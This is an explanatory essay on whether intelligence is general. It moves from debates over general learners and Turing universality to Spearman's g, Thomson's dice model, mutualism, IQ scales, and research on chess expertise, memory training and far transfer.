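Goldblum and colleagues offer experimental evidence that very different problems share some structure. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned to predict new cases, and the researchers proved error bounds that accounted for most of this success. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simpler number sequences, even before training. They conclude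 that one flexible learner with a bias toward simple answers can handle many kinds of problem.

This is good evidence against the view that each subject needs its own kind of learner. It is weaker evidence about nature as a whole, because people collect data mainly where they already expect a pattern. Any structured problems that people never notice would be missing from that data.

"Simple" also needs a definition. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that almost any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some description language, which is the reference machine problem again. They propose to favour methods accessible from a learner's "information vantage point", meaning everything it already has to work with. On this account, a learner can be very broad, but only from a particular starting point. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that every notion of general learning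 depends on an assumed distribution of tasks.

That conclusion rules out universal learning, but one mind could still be good at far more of the problems that arise than another. Goldfeder and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that such breadth can be very great. Finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, so a specialist should outperform a generalist. This argument would hold if effort spent on one task did nothing for the others, but learning to read helps with nearly every subject a student takes up later. They acknowledge that tasks with shared structure can help one another, but add that tasks can also interfere when they compete for the same capacity. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given set of tasks.

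### What pencil and paper add

Hassabis's reply relies on the theory of Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape on which it can read and write symbols. Some Turing machines, like Legg and Hutter's reference machines, are universal, which means they can run any program.

A brain by itself has finite memory, so it is not a universal computer. According to *Turing Complete*, a Middlesex University lecture slide, a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states, becomes Turing complete if it is given an infinite tape. A patient person with a rulebook, a pencil and endless paper to serve as the tape could carry out any program step by step, including the strongest chess program.

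The obstacle to reproducing a computer's work by hand is time. Suppose a computer performs a billion simple steps per second and a person performs one. Without sleeping, the person would need about 32 years to reproduce one second of the computer's work, and an 80-year life would cover about two and a half seconds. Paper helps with limited memory, and checking the work reduces errors, but neither makes the steps much faster. Other people can share the work or continue it after the first person dies, but steps that depend on earlier results still have to wait for those results. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but add that it would hardly matter if they were, because finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny part of the possible problems.

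Hassabis's argument has a second gap, which would remain even with unlimited time. He refers to learning anything computable, but universality in Turing's sense is the ability to run any program someone supplies. A clerk can execute a chess program by hand without learning any chess, and someone else had to write the program.

No single program can learn every computable pattern from examples. Given any program that reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one, a computer can run that program at each step and write down the opposite of its guess. The resulting sequence is computable, but the program gets every bit wrong. The construction resembles Leike and Hutter's buddy environments. A different program could predict the sequence perfectly, and so could a person who had been told how it was made. So Hassabis's claim is true if "data" includes instructions, but false if it means that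 one method of learning from examples works for everything.

Turing-completeness is also a low bar. An old home computer with unlimited storage would meet it, but nobody thinks such a machine is as intelligent as a person. If people are general in a way that matters, it must be because of what they can discover as well as the procedures they can execute.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes this stronger claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. Other minds might think faster or hold more in memory, but he argues that people can make up such differences with computers and other tools. He thinks this ability is all or nothing, so no being could surpass people in what it can understand the way people surpass mice.

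If Deutsch is right, people have crossed a natural threshold. Evolution might easily have stopped short of it, but anything beyond it would differ from people only in speed and capacity. Yudkowsky's line could still extend past humans, but the differences along that part would be less dramatic than those along the part before them.

The ability to carry out any computation does not establish that human intelligence is general. If a vastly superior physicist's understanding of some theory is a program, a person could run that program on paper, but might understand the theory no better than a clerk running a chess program by hand understands chess. Deutsch needs the further premise that human creativity can reach every explanation. The history of science supports this premise only up to a point. People have explained a great deal that their ancestors could not have imagined, but any explanation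 beyond human reach would be missing from that history.

Speed and memory may also matter more than his view suggests. An explanation that would take a person 10,000 years to absorb is out of that person's reach, even if every step is easy. A group could perhaps divide it among many people and generations, but then possibly no one would understand the whole. A mind that grasped it in an afternoon could do things that people could not, though whether to call it "qualitatively" superior seems mostly a matter of taste.

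### General in a limited sense

The AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors (what is built into the system before it starts), experience and the difficulty of generalising. This definition does not require intelligence to be universal. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure, at least for tasks like chess. If a program plays well because its designers wrote the strategy into it, that skill adds little to its measured intelligence.

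The definition explicitly includes the scope, and Chollet says that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it doesn't seem to be one. People understand that a general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses, not every possible illness.

Their alternative, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, is close to Chollet's. It is the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by the speed of learning. Unlike Chollet, they refuse to call this ability general, and they reject human performance as the benchmark. They leave "useful" undefined, so their measure also depends on someone choosing which tasks count.

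### What is left to disagree about

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about what "general" means. Both accept that people are finite, that finite learners must specialise to some extent, and that Carlsen loses to computers because he has too little memory and time. LeCun even told an audience in India in February 2026 that "adaptability is the hallmark of true intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Nothing, including a person, is general in the sense of being able to learn every computable task. But the claim that human intelligence is general requires only that people can learn a very wide range of tasks, including many that nobody faced when the brain evolved, and they plainly can.

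The two sides do disagree about how far human learning extends beyond the tasks evolution prepared people for. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within that range but often cannot reach a high level outside it. Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft suggest that the range is not narrow, since our ancestors needed neither. But if it includes anything people can reach by combining old abilities in new ways, it is hard to say what would fall outside it, and Goldfeder and colleagues' claim risks becoming as circular as the one they criticise. To make their claim testable, they would have to say in advance which learnable tasks people should find difficult.

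Deutsch's disagreement with LeCun is also about facts, namely whether there are explanations that people could never understand with any amount of help. No one knows how to settle it. The failure to find such an explanation so far is weak evidence that none exist, for the reason LeCun gives.

A more tractable question is how people can learn such different skills. A person who can learn medicine, plumbing and chess might use the same few mechanisms for all three, or largely separate ones. We can't tell which from the number of possible functions or the theory of Turing machines, because both kinds of mind could learn the same tasks.

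## What the g factor measures

Mental test scores bear on this question because unrelated mechanisms should produce unrelated scores. A pupil's marks in French are quite a good guide to her marks in algebra, which suggests that people don't learn languages and mathematics with entirely separate mechanisms.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman measured this in 1904. He tested how finely 123 people, most of them schoolchildren, could tell apart sounds, lights or weights, and compared the results with several estimates of their intelligence. One estimate came from the oldest child he tested at a village school, who ranked the others for common sense. His clearest results came from a preparatory school, where he had marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, a test of pitch and a ranking in music. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank people identically, and 0 means that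 one doesn't help predict the other. All 15 correlations among the six measures were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Music correlated more strongly with classics, at 0.63, than with pitch.

Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single common ability. In his model, each measure reflects that ability to some degree, called its loading, and otherwise depends on influences specific to that measure. The correlation between two measures is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. One can test this on any four measures, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same product for each split, because each product contains the same four loadings.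 For the four school subjects, Spearman's figures give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close for a sample of a few dozen boys.

He also made the much bolder claim that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination wholly coincide. In the village school, the two correlated at only 0.38 on average, but he got almost exactly 1 after correcting for errors of measurement. The correction treats anything specific to hearing, sight or the sense of weight as error. Even if the correction is sound, the result applies only to what the three senses have in common, which was not much, since they correlated with one another at 0.25.

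The positive manifold has held up well. Han van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), call it robust across kinds of task and across populations, although they reject Spearman's explanation of it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, or spread, in people's scores on a set of tests. The remaining variance also has some structure. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll surveyed the existing factor analyses and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow ones at the bottom. Krakauer also cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, who found that the g factors from independently constructed test batteries correlate at more than 0.95, so g does not depend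 on one publisher's choice of tests.

### Extracting a factor by hand

Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Rescaling each to a variance of 1 makes them comparable and brings the total variance to 4. We then look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise we could increase the variance just by using larger weights.

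The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of one half. Each of the four tests contributes a quarter to the variance of the weighted sum, for a total of 1. Each of the six pairs of tests contributes 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, which adds another 1.5. The sum therefore has a variance of 2.5, which is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations and 62.5 per cent of the tests' total variance of 4. The rest of the variance lies in differences between tests, such as a person's score on the first test minus their score on the second. If the weights are again scaled so that their squares add up to 1, this difference has a variance of 0.5. Three independent differences of this kind are possible, and 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.

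If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For sixteen tests that correlate at 0.5, that is 53 per cent. The same method gives about 68 per cent for Spearman's six measures.

The calculation of g uses only the correlations between tests, so it cannot show why the tests correlate. In *The Fundamental Intuition*, published in Cato Unbound, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer describes tests that draw on two completely unrelated abilities. Some tests need more of the first and some more of the second, but having more of either never lowers a score. All the correlations will then be positive.

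A large first component can be misleading. Suppose four tests draw on two unrelated abilities. Two of the tests have loadings of 0.8 on the first ability and 0.4 on the second, and the other two have the reverse. Tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8, and tests of different kinds at 0.64. The first component accounts for 77 per cent of the variance, more than in the example above, even though there is no general ability and the component is just the average of the two unrelated ones.

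Turkheimer compares g to a line of longitude, which is useful on a map but is not a physical feature of the Earth. Any set of correlated tests has a first component, the dimension that accounts for the most variation in scores, and he thinks psychologists created g by naming that dimension. The comparison seems a little unfair, because the position of the prime meridian is a convention, whereas the data determine the first component once someone has chosen the tests. But he is right that a large first component is not evidence of a single cause.

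### Thomson's dice

Spearman's evidence for a general ability was that test scores correlated positively and that the products of certain pairs of correlations matched, as his explanation required. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916) that this pattern can also arise without a general ability.

Thomson used dice. If someone throws a handful of dice, records the total, then leaves half of them lying and throws the rest again, the first and second totals correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because half the dice are common to both. If the two throws use different numbers of dice, the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number in each throw. Two of Thomson's imaginary tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, so they correlated at 5/√420, or 0.244.

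Thomson designed ten tests that drew on 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each, and the other 36 to between two and five tests. No die counted towards more than half the tests, so nothing in the design resembled a general factor. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for an imaginary class of 36 boys, then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, on which a perfect result was 1. The marks scored 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 subjects even to begin to distinguish this arrangement from one with a general factor.

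Thomson had chosen the arrangement to make his point, and Spearman objected to that. In later versions Thomson left the overlap to chance. If the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random half of them, then any two tests share about 250 of their 500 elements. They therefore correlate at 0.5 on average, and four such tests give the same table of correlations as in the hand calculation. With only four tests, about 62 elements would happen to be in all of them, and someone might call those a small general ability. With 20 tests, almost certainly no element would be in all of them, but the correlations would still be around 0.5.

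The sampling model also explains why different batteries produce nearly the same g. If two batteries each contain 20 tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the batteries' total scores will correlate at 20/21, or about 0.95. This holds whether the correlations come from one ability or from random overlap. Johnson's result is therefore good evidence that g is stable, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

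In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) reasonably objects that every bond in Thomson's later model can in principle contribute to any test, so the bonds are just general ability cut into pieces. The expected correlation between two tests is √(p₁ × p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of the bonds they draw on. This has the same form as Spearman's product of loadings. Tredoux also criticizes the model for never explaining how the mind would divide a problem among hundreds of bonds and then combine the partial answers.

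The second complaint seems fair if bonds are meant to describe how the mind works. The first does not apply to the 1916 dice model, in which no die could affect more than five tests. Even for the later model, it matters whether general ability is one thing or 1,000. If it is 1,000, two people with the same total could have almost entirely different strengths, and a researcher looking for the cause of g in the brain would find many causes. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He claimed only that the correlations could not settle the question.

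### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they share ingredients. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that they could correlate without sharing any, if abilities help one another to develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. The researchers call this mutualism, and they borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another's presence. Each ability x grows according to

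dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is how fast ability i is growing. The first term on the right describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit Kᵢ, which stands for biological constraints (not Kolmogorov complexity). The number aᵢ sets the pace. The second term adds the help from every other ability j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help.

Growth stops when the right side reaches zero, which gives xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. The main simulation had 16 abilities, an average limit of 3 and a strength of 0.05 for every link. An average ability therefore settles where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12, four times what it would reach alone.

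The researchers simulated 1,000 people, drawing each person's 16 limits independently, so a high limit for one ability did not make a high limit for another more likely. The abilities nevertheless correlated at close to 0.5, and a model with a single factor fitted the results well. This happens because, in the equation, raising one limit by 1 raises that ability by about 1.14 and each of the other 15 by about 0.19. People who happen to have somewhat higher limits overall therefore do better at everything, though one may owe this to a high limit for memory and another to a high limit for language. When the researchers set the links between abilities to zero, the correlations disappeared.

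The correlations between abilities stayed mostly positive even when about a fifth of the links between them were harmful. A design with four clusters of strongly linked abilities reproduced the kind of hierarchy Carroll described.

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a third alternative, process overlap theory, in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes, but they do not treat those processes as interchangeable. Almost any difficult problem requires a person to stay focused and hold intermediate results in mind, as well as to use a more specific ability, such as vocabulary or rotating shapes mentally. Because a failure in either the general or the specific processes leads to a wrong answer, weak attention can limit someone's score on many tests, however good their vocabulary is. In this theory, g summarises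 the combined effect of several domain-general processes.

### Telling the explanations apart

More data of the usual kind will not distinguish between these theories. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), which compares Thomson's model with Spearman's, calls them statistically indistinguishable but radically different accounts of how the brain works. The main mutualism simulation is also equivalent to a factor model with equal loadings, but van der Maas and colleagues note that other versions, such as one in which the helpful links form a circle, do not match any factor model.

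The notebook page *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations. Apart from noise, a model with only a few factors restricts which combinations of scores are possible, just as points on a sheet of paper are restricted to a plane. Thomson's model, which has more elements than tests, apparently has no such restriction. The page presents this as a tentative idea that still needs to be worked out.

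If g is one thing in the brain, researchers should eventually be able to find it. They have proposed several candidates, including mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. Van der Maas and colleagues agree that these play a major role in intelligence, but say that psychologists have not generally accepted any of them as the single cause. Another twenty years without finding one would be evidence for the alternatives, though not proof that there is no single cause.

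The effects of brain damage are evidence against the simplest form of Thomson's theory. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued that if every task draws on a random sample of the whole mind, an injury should weaken every ability a little, yet some injuries impair one narrow function and leave the rest intact. They also pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks must have many elements in common. Process overlap theory seems to fit the evidence from brain damage better, since an injury could destroy a specific process without affecting the shared ones.

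Mutualism can also be tested in children. It holds that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop, so early scores should predict adult scores poorly. In 1949 the psychologist Nancy Bayley reported essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at 18, and many later studies have found the same. This matches the prediction, but tests for infants may also measure different things from tests for adults, which would explain the result without mutualism. A better method is to follow the same people for years. If mutualism is right, then of two children who reason equally well, the one with the larger vocabulary should afterwards improve faster at reasoning.

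### Differences between people

All these theories explain differences between people, and g leaves out whatever people have in common. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation, recognise a friend and guess what someone else is trying to do. These are considerable abilities, but they contribute almost nothing to g because people hardly differ in them.

The size of g also depends on who takes the tests. When researchers at Columbia University found that students' grades had almost no correlation with their results on laboratory tests, part of Spearman's reply was that universities select able people, and that correlations shrink when the people tested are similar. The statistical point is correct.

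IQ scores depend on a comparison group in an even more direct way. The psychologist Earl Hunt, in *Human Intelligence*, gives the modern formula. Take a person's raw score Y, subtract the average M of a reference group of the same age, and divide by the group's standard deviation S, a measure of how widely its scores spread. Then

IQ = 15 × (Y − M)/S + 100

An IQ score describes a person's standing among other people. Someone who answers 48 questions correctly has an IQ of 115 if the group's average is 40 and its standard deviation is 8, but an IQ of 100 if the average is 48. The scale has no meaningful zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

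IQ scores form a bell curve because test makers choose the mix of easy and hard questions that produces one. Hunt contrasts this with height, which can be defined without reference to any particular measuring stick. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34 per cent of the population, from 115 to 130 past another 14 per cent, and from 130 to 145 past only 2 per cent. There is no independent measure of ability to show whether IQ points or the number of people passed better reflects the size of each step. IQ is therefore an ordinal scale, which ranks people without measuring the distances between them, although its evenly spaced scores make it look like an interval scale.

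At the extremes, IQ scores cannot even rank people. If the bell curve held exactly, an IQ of 200 would occur about once in 76 billion people, far more than are alive to form a reference group. For a similar reason, a chimpanzee has no IQ. Someone could give it a few of the easier puzzles, but its score would only be the number of human standard deviations it fell below the human average.

### What the scores predict

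The tests are still useful. According to The Psychologist, about half of the variance in people's scores is stable from age 11 to about 80. Krakauer describes g as a strong predictor of educational attainment, job performance and health. Even Turkheimer, who thinks there is "practically everything" wrong with the concept, accepts that g is useful for broad predictions about job performance.

Researchers disagree about how well g predicts job performance. They can usually study only people an employer has already hired, and if the employer chose them partly by test score, the lowest scorers are missing. If test scores and performance correlate at 0.5 among all applicants, but the scores of those hired vary only 60 per cent as much, the correlation among those hired will be about 0.33. Researchers therefore adjust their figures upwards, and for many years the standard estimate was 0.51.

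In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had applied large adjustments to many studies that did not need them, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Other personnel psychologists replied that selection also affects studies of existing employees, and that leaving out the adjustment therefore makes the tests look worse than they are.

When two workers are chosen at random, the one with the higher test score will be the better worker about 67 per cent of the time if the correlation is 0.51, assuming test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve. If the correlation is 0.31, the figure is 60 per cent. An employer with thousands of applicants would gain a good deal from a test with either correlation, but neither test would predict one particular applicant's performance very accurately.

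A test can predict performance well without measuring a single cause. Hunt notes that the Chinese and British empires chose fairly competent officials by examining them on poetry, Confucius or Horace. He suggests, as Thomson could have, that such examinations work, though imperfectly, because the skills needed to master the classics partly overlap with those needed to run an empire.

### From ranking people to ranking minds

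The positive manifold does help to rank people. In the example of four tests that correlate at 0.5, a total that counts them equally correlates at 0.91 with one that gives 70 per cent of the weight to the first test and 10 per cent to each of the others, so the two totals put people in much the same order. If the tests were uncorrelated, the two totals would correlate at 0.69. Chilson and Schwitzgebel relied on Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are fairly separate, but the evidence is against that view for the abilities that mental tests cover.

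The order is still only approximate, since 40 to 60 per cent of the variance lies outside the first factor. Hunt observes that everyone would call both Albert Einstein and Thomas Jefferson highly intelligent, but it is hard to say which was more so, because they were brilliant in different ways. This looks like a partial order, with many clear comparisons between people who are far apart and fewer among those near the top.

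The ranking does not extend to other minds, because its weights come from the way people happen to differ. Taller people tend to have longer arms and feet, so a first component of human body measurements would be a sensible measure of size. It would describe a giraffe badly, because giraffes do not differ from people in the way that tall people differ from short ones. A similar problem arises between human generations. The political scientist James Flynn, whose essay Turkheimer was answering, found that IQ scores had risen from one generation to the next, but much more on some parts of the tests than on others. Linda Gottfredson, a defender of g, replied that this does not break g into separate abilities. She may be right about people tested at the same time, but because the rise was uneven, scores moved over the century along a different line from the one that best separates people today.

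Researchers have reported general factors in mice and in the benchmark scores of language models. Each factor ranks the members of its own group, so finding a factor in each of two groups does not put both groups on one scale. To compare a mouse with a person, someone would have to give both the same tasks and decide how much each task counts.

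## How narrow expert skill is

Most mental tests use tasks that, unlike expert skills, nobody has spent years practising. A chess grandmaster may have a powerful mind that would have done well at almost anything, or may simply know a great deal about chess. Psychologists have tried to tell these possibilities apart by giving experts an altered version of their own task, and by training ordinary people in one skill and testing them on another.

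### Memory for chess positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. He also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then set it up again almost perfectly. Chase and Simon repeated this memory test in *Perception in Chess* (1973) with a master, a good amateur and a beginner, using middle-game positions of about 25 pieces. On average, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. But when the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

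A generally superior memory would have helped with the random positions too. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. On this account, everyone can hold only a few items in mind at once, but for a master each item may be a group of four or five pieces.

Experts keep a small advantage on random material, although textbooks came to report that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players remembered more of the random positions than the weakest. The exception was the 1973 study, which had three players. For every 400 extra points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, players recalled about one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real one.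 Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage outside chess. Experts recalled more scrambled material than novices in 49 of 55 experiments, which covered chess and other fields such as music and computer programming. The correlation between skill and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished.

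Both reviews attribute the remaining advantage to chunks, because masters know more patterns and a random board contains a few familiar ones by chance. Gobet and Simon rejected the alternative that masters have better general memory, partly because earlier studies had found no difference in general ability between chess players and other people. That reason no longer holds, since Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests. Better general memory might therefore explain part of the one-piece advantage, but it does not explain why the advantage is five times as large for positions from real games.

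*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes an experiment that shows how knowledge affects memory within a single person. Go and gomoku use the same board and stones, but go players try to surround the opponent's stones and gomoku players try to get five in a row. Two researchers taught people both games, then showed them the same arrangement of stones as a go position and as a gomoku position, rotating it and swapping the colours so that nobody noticed it was the same. When people thought they were looking at go, they remembered the stones that mattered in go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku, and the reverse happened when they thought it was gomoku.

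### A student who learned to remember digits

Experts are already skilled when they reach the laboratory, so researchers cannot know how good their memory was to begin with. In *Skilled Memory* (1980), Chase and Ericsson avoided this problem by training a student with average memory, whom they call SF. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he didn't. Over two years and more than 250 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to about 80.

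On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit. On the fifth he began to treat groups of digits as running times, and his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Because 896 makes no sense as a time, he remembered it as 89.6, the age of a very old man. He also learned to arrange the groups in a fixed way so that he could recall them in order.

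SF's span for random consonants was still about 7, because he had found a quick way to store digits in long-term memory without enlarging his short-term memory. The method worked only for material that he could turn into times, ages or dates.

Other people can learn to do the same. A second person learned SF's system and reached 68 digits. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more people with average spans who learned to repeat lists of 80 to 90 digits, this time by turning the digits into historical dates or concrete nouns.

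Many intelligence tests include a digit-repetition task because the number of digits people can repeat correlates with their other abilities. After his training, SF would have far exceeded the top score on that task, but there is no reason to expect he would have done better on the rest of the test. A correlation between two abilities across people does not mean that training one will improve the other.

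### Does practice at one thing help with another?

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise small tasks of attention, such as marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. After one person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, the time needed for a set of verbs fell from 10 minutes 17 seconds to 7 minutes 11 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. The time for other parts of speech hardly changed, from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

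Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that their experiments were rough and that single results were unreliable. They also tested eight people twice with no training in between. These people still became 5 to 14 per cent faster, so some of the trained group's gains probably came from taking the tests twice. Some training did transfer to similar tasks. People who had practised finding words with e and s became noticeably more accurate at finding words with s and p on similar pages. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this to elements the two tasks shared, such as looking for an s.

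Far transfer is improvement on a task unlike the one that was practised. Stronger chess players score higher on tests of reasoning and memory, but only training experiments can show whether this is far transfer from chess or whether clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

Sala and Gobet's 2017 article pools such experiments on children and young adolescents. Those who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than control groups on cognitive and school tests. The difference was 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training. But many of the control groups were passive, meaning the children carried on as usual. Children who get an exciting new activity and expect it to help may do better for that reason alone. An active control group gets a different new activity, so both groups have something to be excited about.

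Music training gave an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations over passive control groups and 0.03 over active ones, equivalent to nearly 4 IQ points and less than half a point. For working-memory training, the advantages were 0.18 and 0.05. The only chess study with an active control group found an effect of 0.10. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme had reached much the same conclusion about working-memory training from 87 publications.

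Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants, including studies of video games. The average far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones trained, was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to 0.00 when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias.

Researchers who develop training programmes object to such averages. Gobet and Sala quote a 2019 article by 48 of them, which starts from the premise that different kinds of training will have different effects. If so, an average of zero could hide a programme that works. Gobet and Sala reply that the results vary no more than they would by chance. To show how chance can mislead, they use 30 simulated studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The true correlation was 0.33 in every study, but only 19 found a statistically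 significant one, and whether a study did so seemed to depend on the size of the organisation. Their reply is convincing for working-memory training, which has 70 samples with active control groups, but much weaker for chess, which has three.

Researchers disagree about how much the control group matters. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* calls it the key reason earlier studies disagreed. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which it made no difference, but also describes the evidence for far transfer as practically non-existent. Of the recent studies of older adults in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, six reported far transfer, and only one of those had an active control group. In that study, people who played a computerised card game improved on a reasoning test,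 and the improvement lasted at least four months. The game may have improved their reasoning, but with so many experiments, a few would give positive results by chance.

These findings don't rule out mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow. In the theory's main simulation, a gain in one ability raises each of the others by a sixth as much. If training improves memory by 0.45 standard deviations, mutualism would therefore predict a gain of about 0.075 in other abilities. The measured effect was 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15, which is compatible with that prediction and also with no transfer.

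### Practice and talent

If skills are so specific, experts must learn most of what they know in their own field. Ericsson and Charness (1994) argue in *Expert Performance* that practice matters much more than innate capacity, and that elite performers typically start very young and practice under supervision for more than a decade. Ericsson called the most useful kind of practice deliberate practice. It consists of tasks, often set by a teacher, that target particular weaknesses and give feedback.

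Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this view in 2014 by pooling 88 studies. Deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sport, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in the professions. Ericsson replied that many of the studies had counted activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice. His complaint is reasonable, because a poor measure of practice makes practice look less important than it is. But his claim becomes true by definition if only practice that works counts as deliberate.

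Like the size of g, these percentages depend on who is in the studies. Practice would explain much more of the variance in chess skill if the studies included people who had never played.

Players still differ widely in how much practice they need. In a 2007 study of Argentine players by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, one player became a master after about 3,000 hours, while another took more than 23,000. Intelligence may explain some of this. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found in 2016 that reasoning ability correlated with chess skill at 0.24, or about 6 per cent of the variance. In 2019 Nemanja Vaci and colleagues combined the intelligence test scores of 90 Austrian players with records of their chess careers, and found that the more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice.

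### How narrow skills can produce a g factor

Differences in learning speed would be enough to make people's abilities correlate, even though practising one skill does so little for others. Suppose that someone's level in any skill is their learning speed multiplied by the hours they have practised it. Speed is the same for all of a person's skills, but varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average. Hours vary by the same percentage, independently for each skill. Any two skills then correlate at about 0.48, although practising one adds nothing to the other.

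If the hours vary three times as much, the correlation falls to about 0.09. This could help explain why marks in different school subjects correlate so strongly. Pupils in the same class spend similar amounts of time on French and algebra, whereas some adults play chess every day and others never do.

Real learning is more complicated, because progress slows down and related skills share elements. But the example shows that general ability can affect how fast people learn many skills, even when each skill is specific to its own domain.

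### Savants

Savants are the extreme case of narrow skill. They have a serious mental disability, often with autism, but one outstanding ability, such as naming the day of the week for almost any date. In 1985 John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor described a young autistic man who could play a Grieg piano piece almost perfectly after hearing it a few times. He did far worse with a Bartók piece that didn't follow the usual rules of harmony. Like the chess master, he seems to have relied on familiar structure.

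Savants show that someone can be exceptional in one field despite low general ability. General ability may still matter in other fields, because savant skills occur mostly in a few areas, such as music, drawing, arithmetic and calendar calculation, which have regular patterns that a person can study alone for hours.

### What people can do and what they could learn

The experiments on expertise are mainly evidence of a limit on how many different things a person can already do well. Someone who is outstanding at ten very different things has probably had to learn most of them separately. A brilliant performance is also weak evidence of general ability unless we know how much practice went into it. This is a good reason for Chollet's definition of intelligence to take experience into account.

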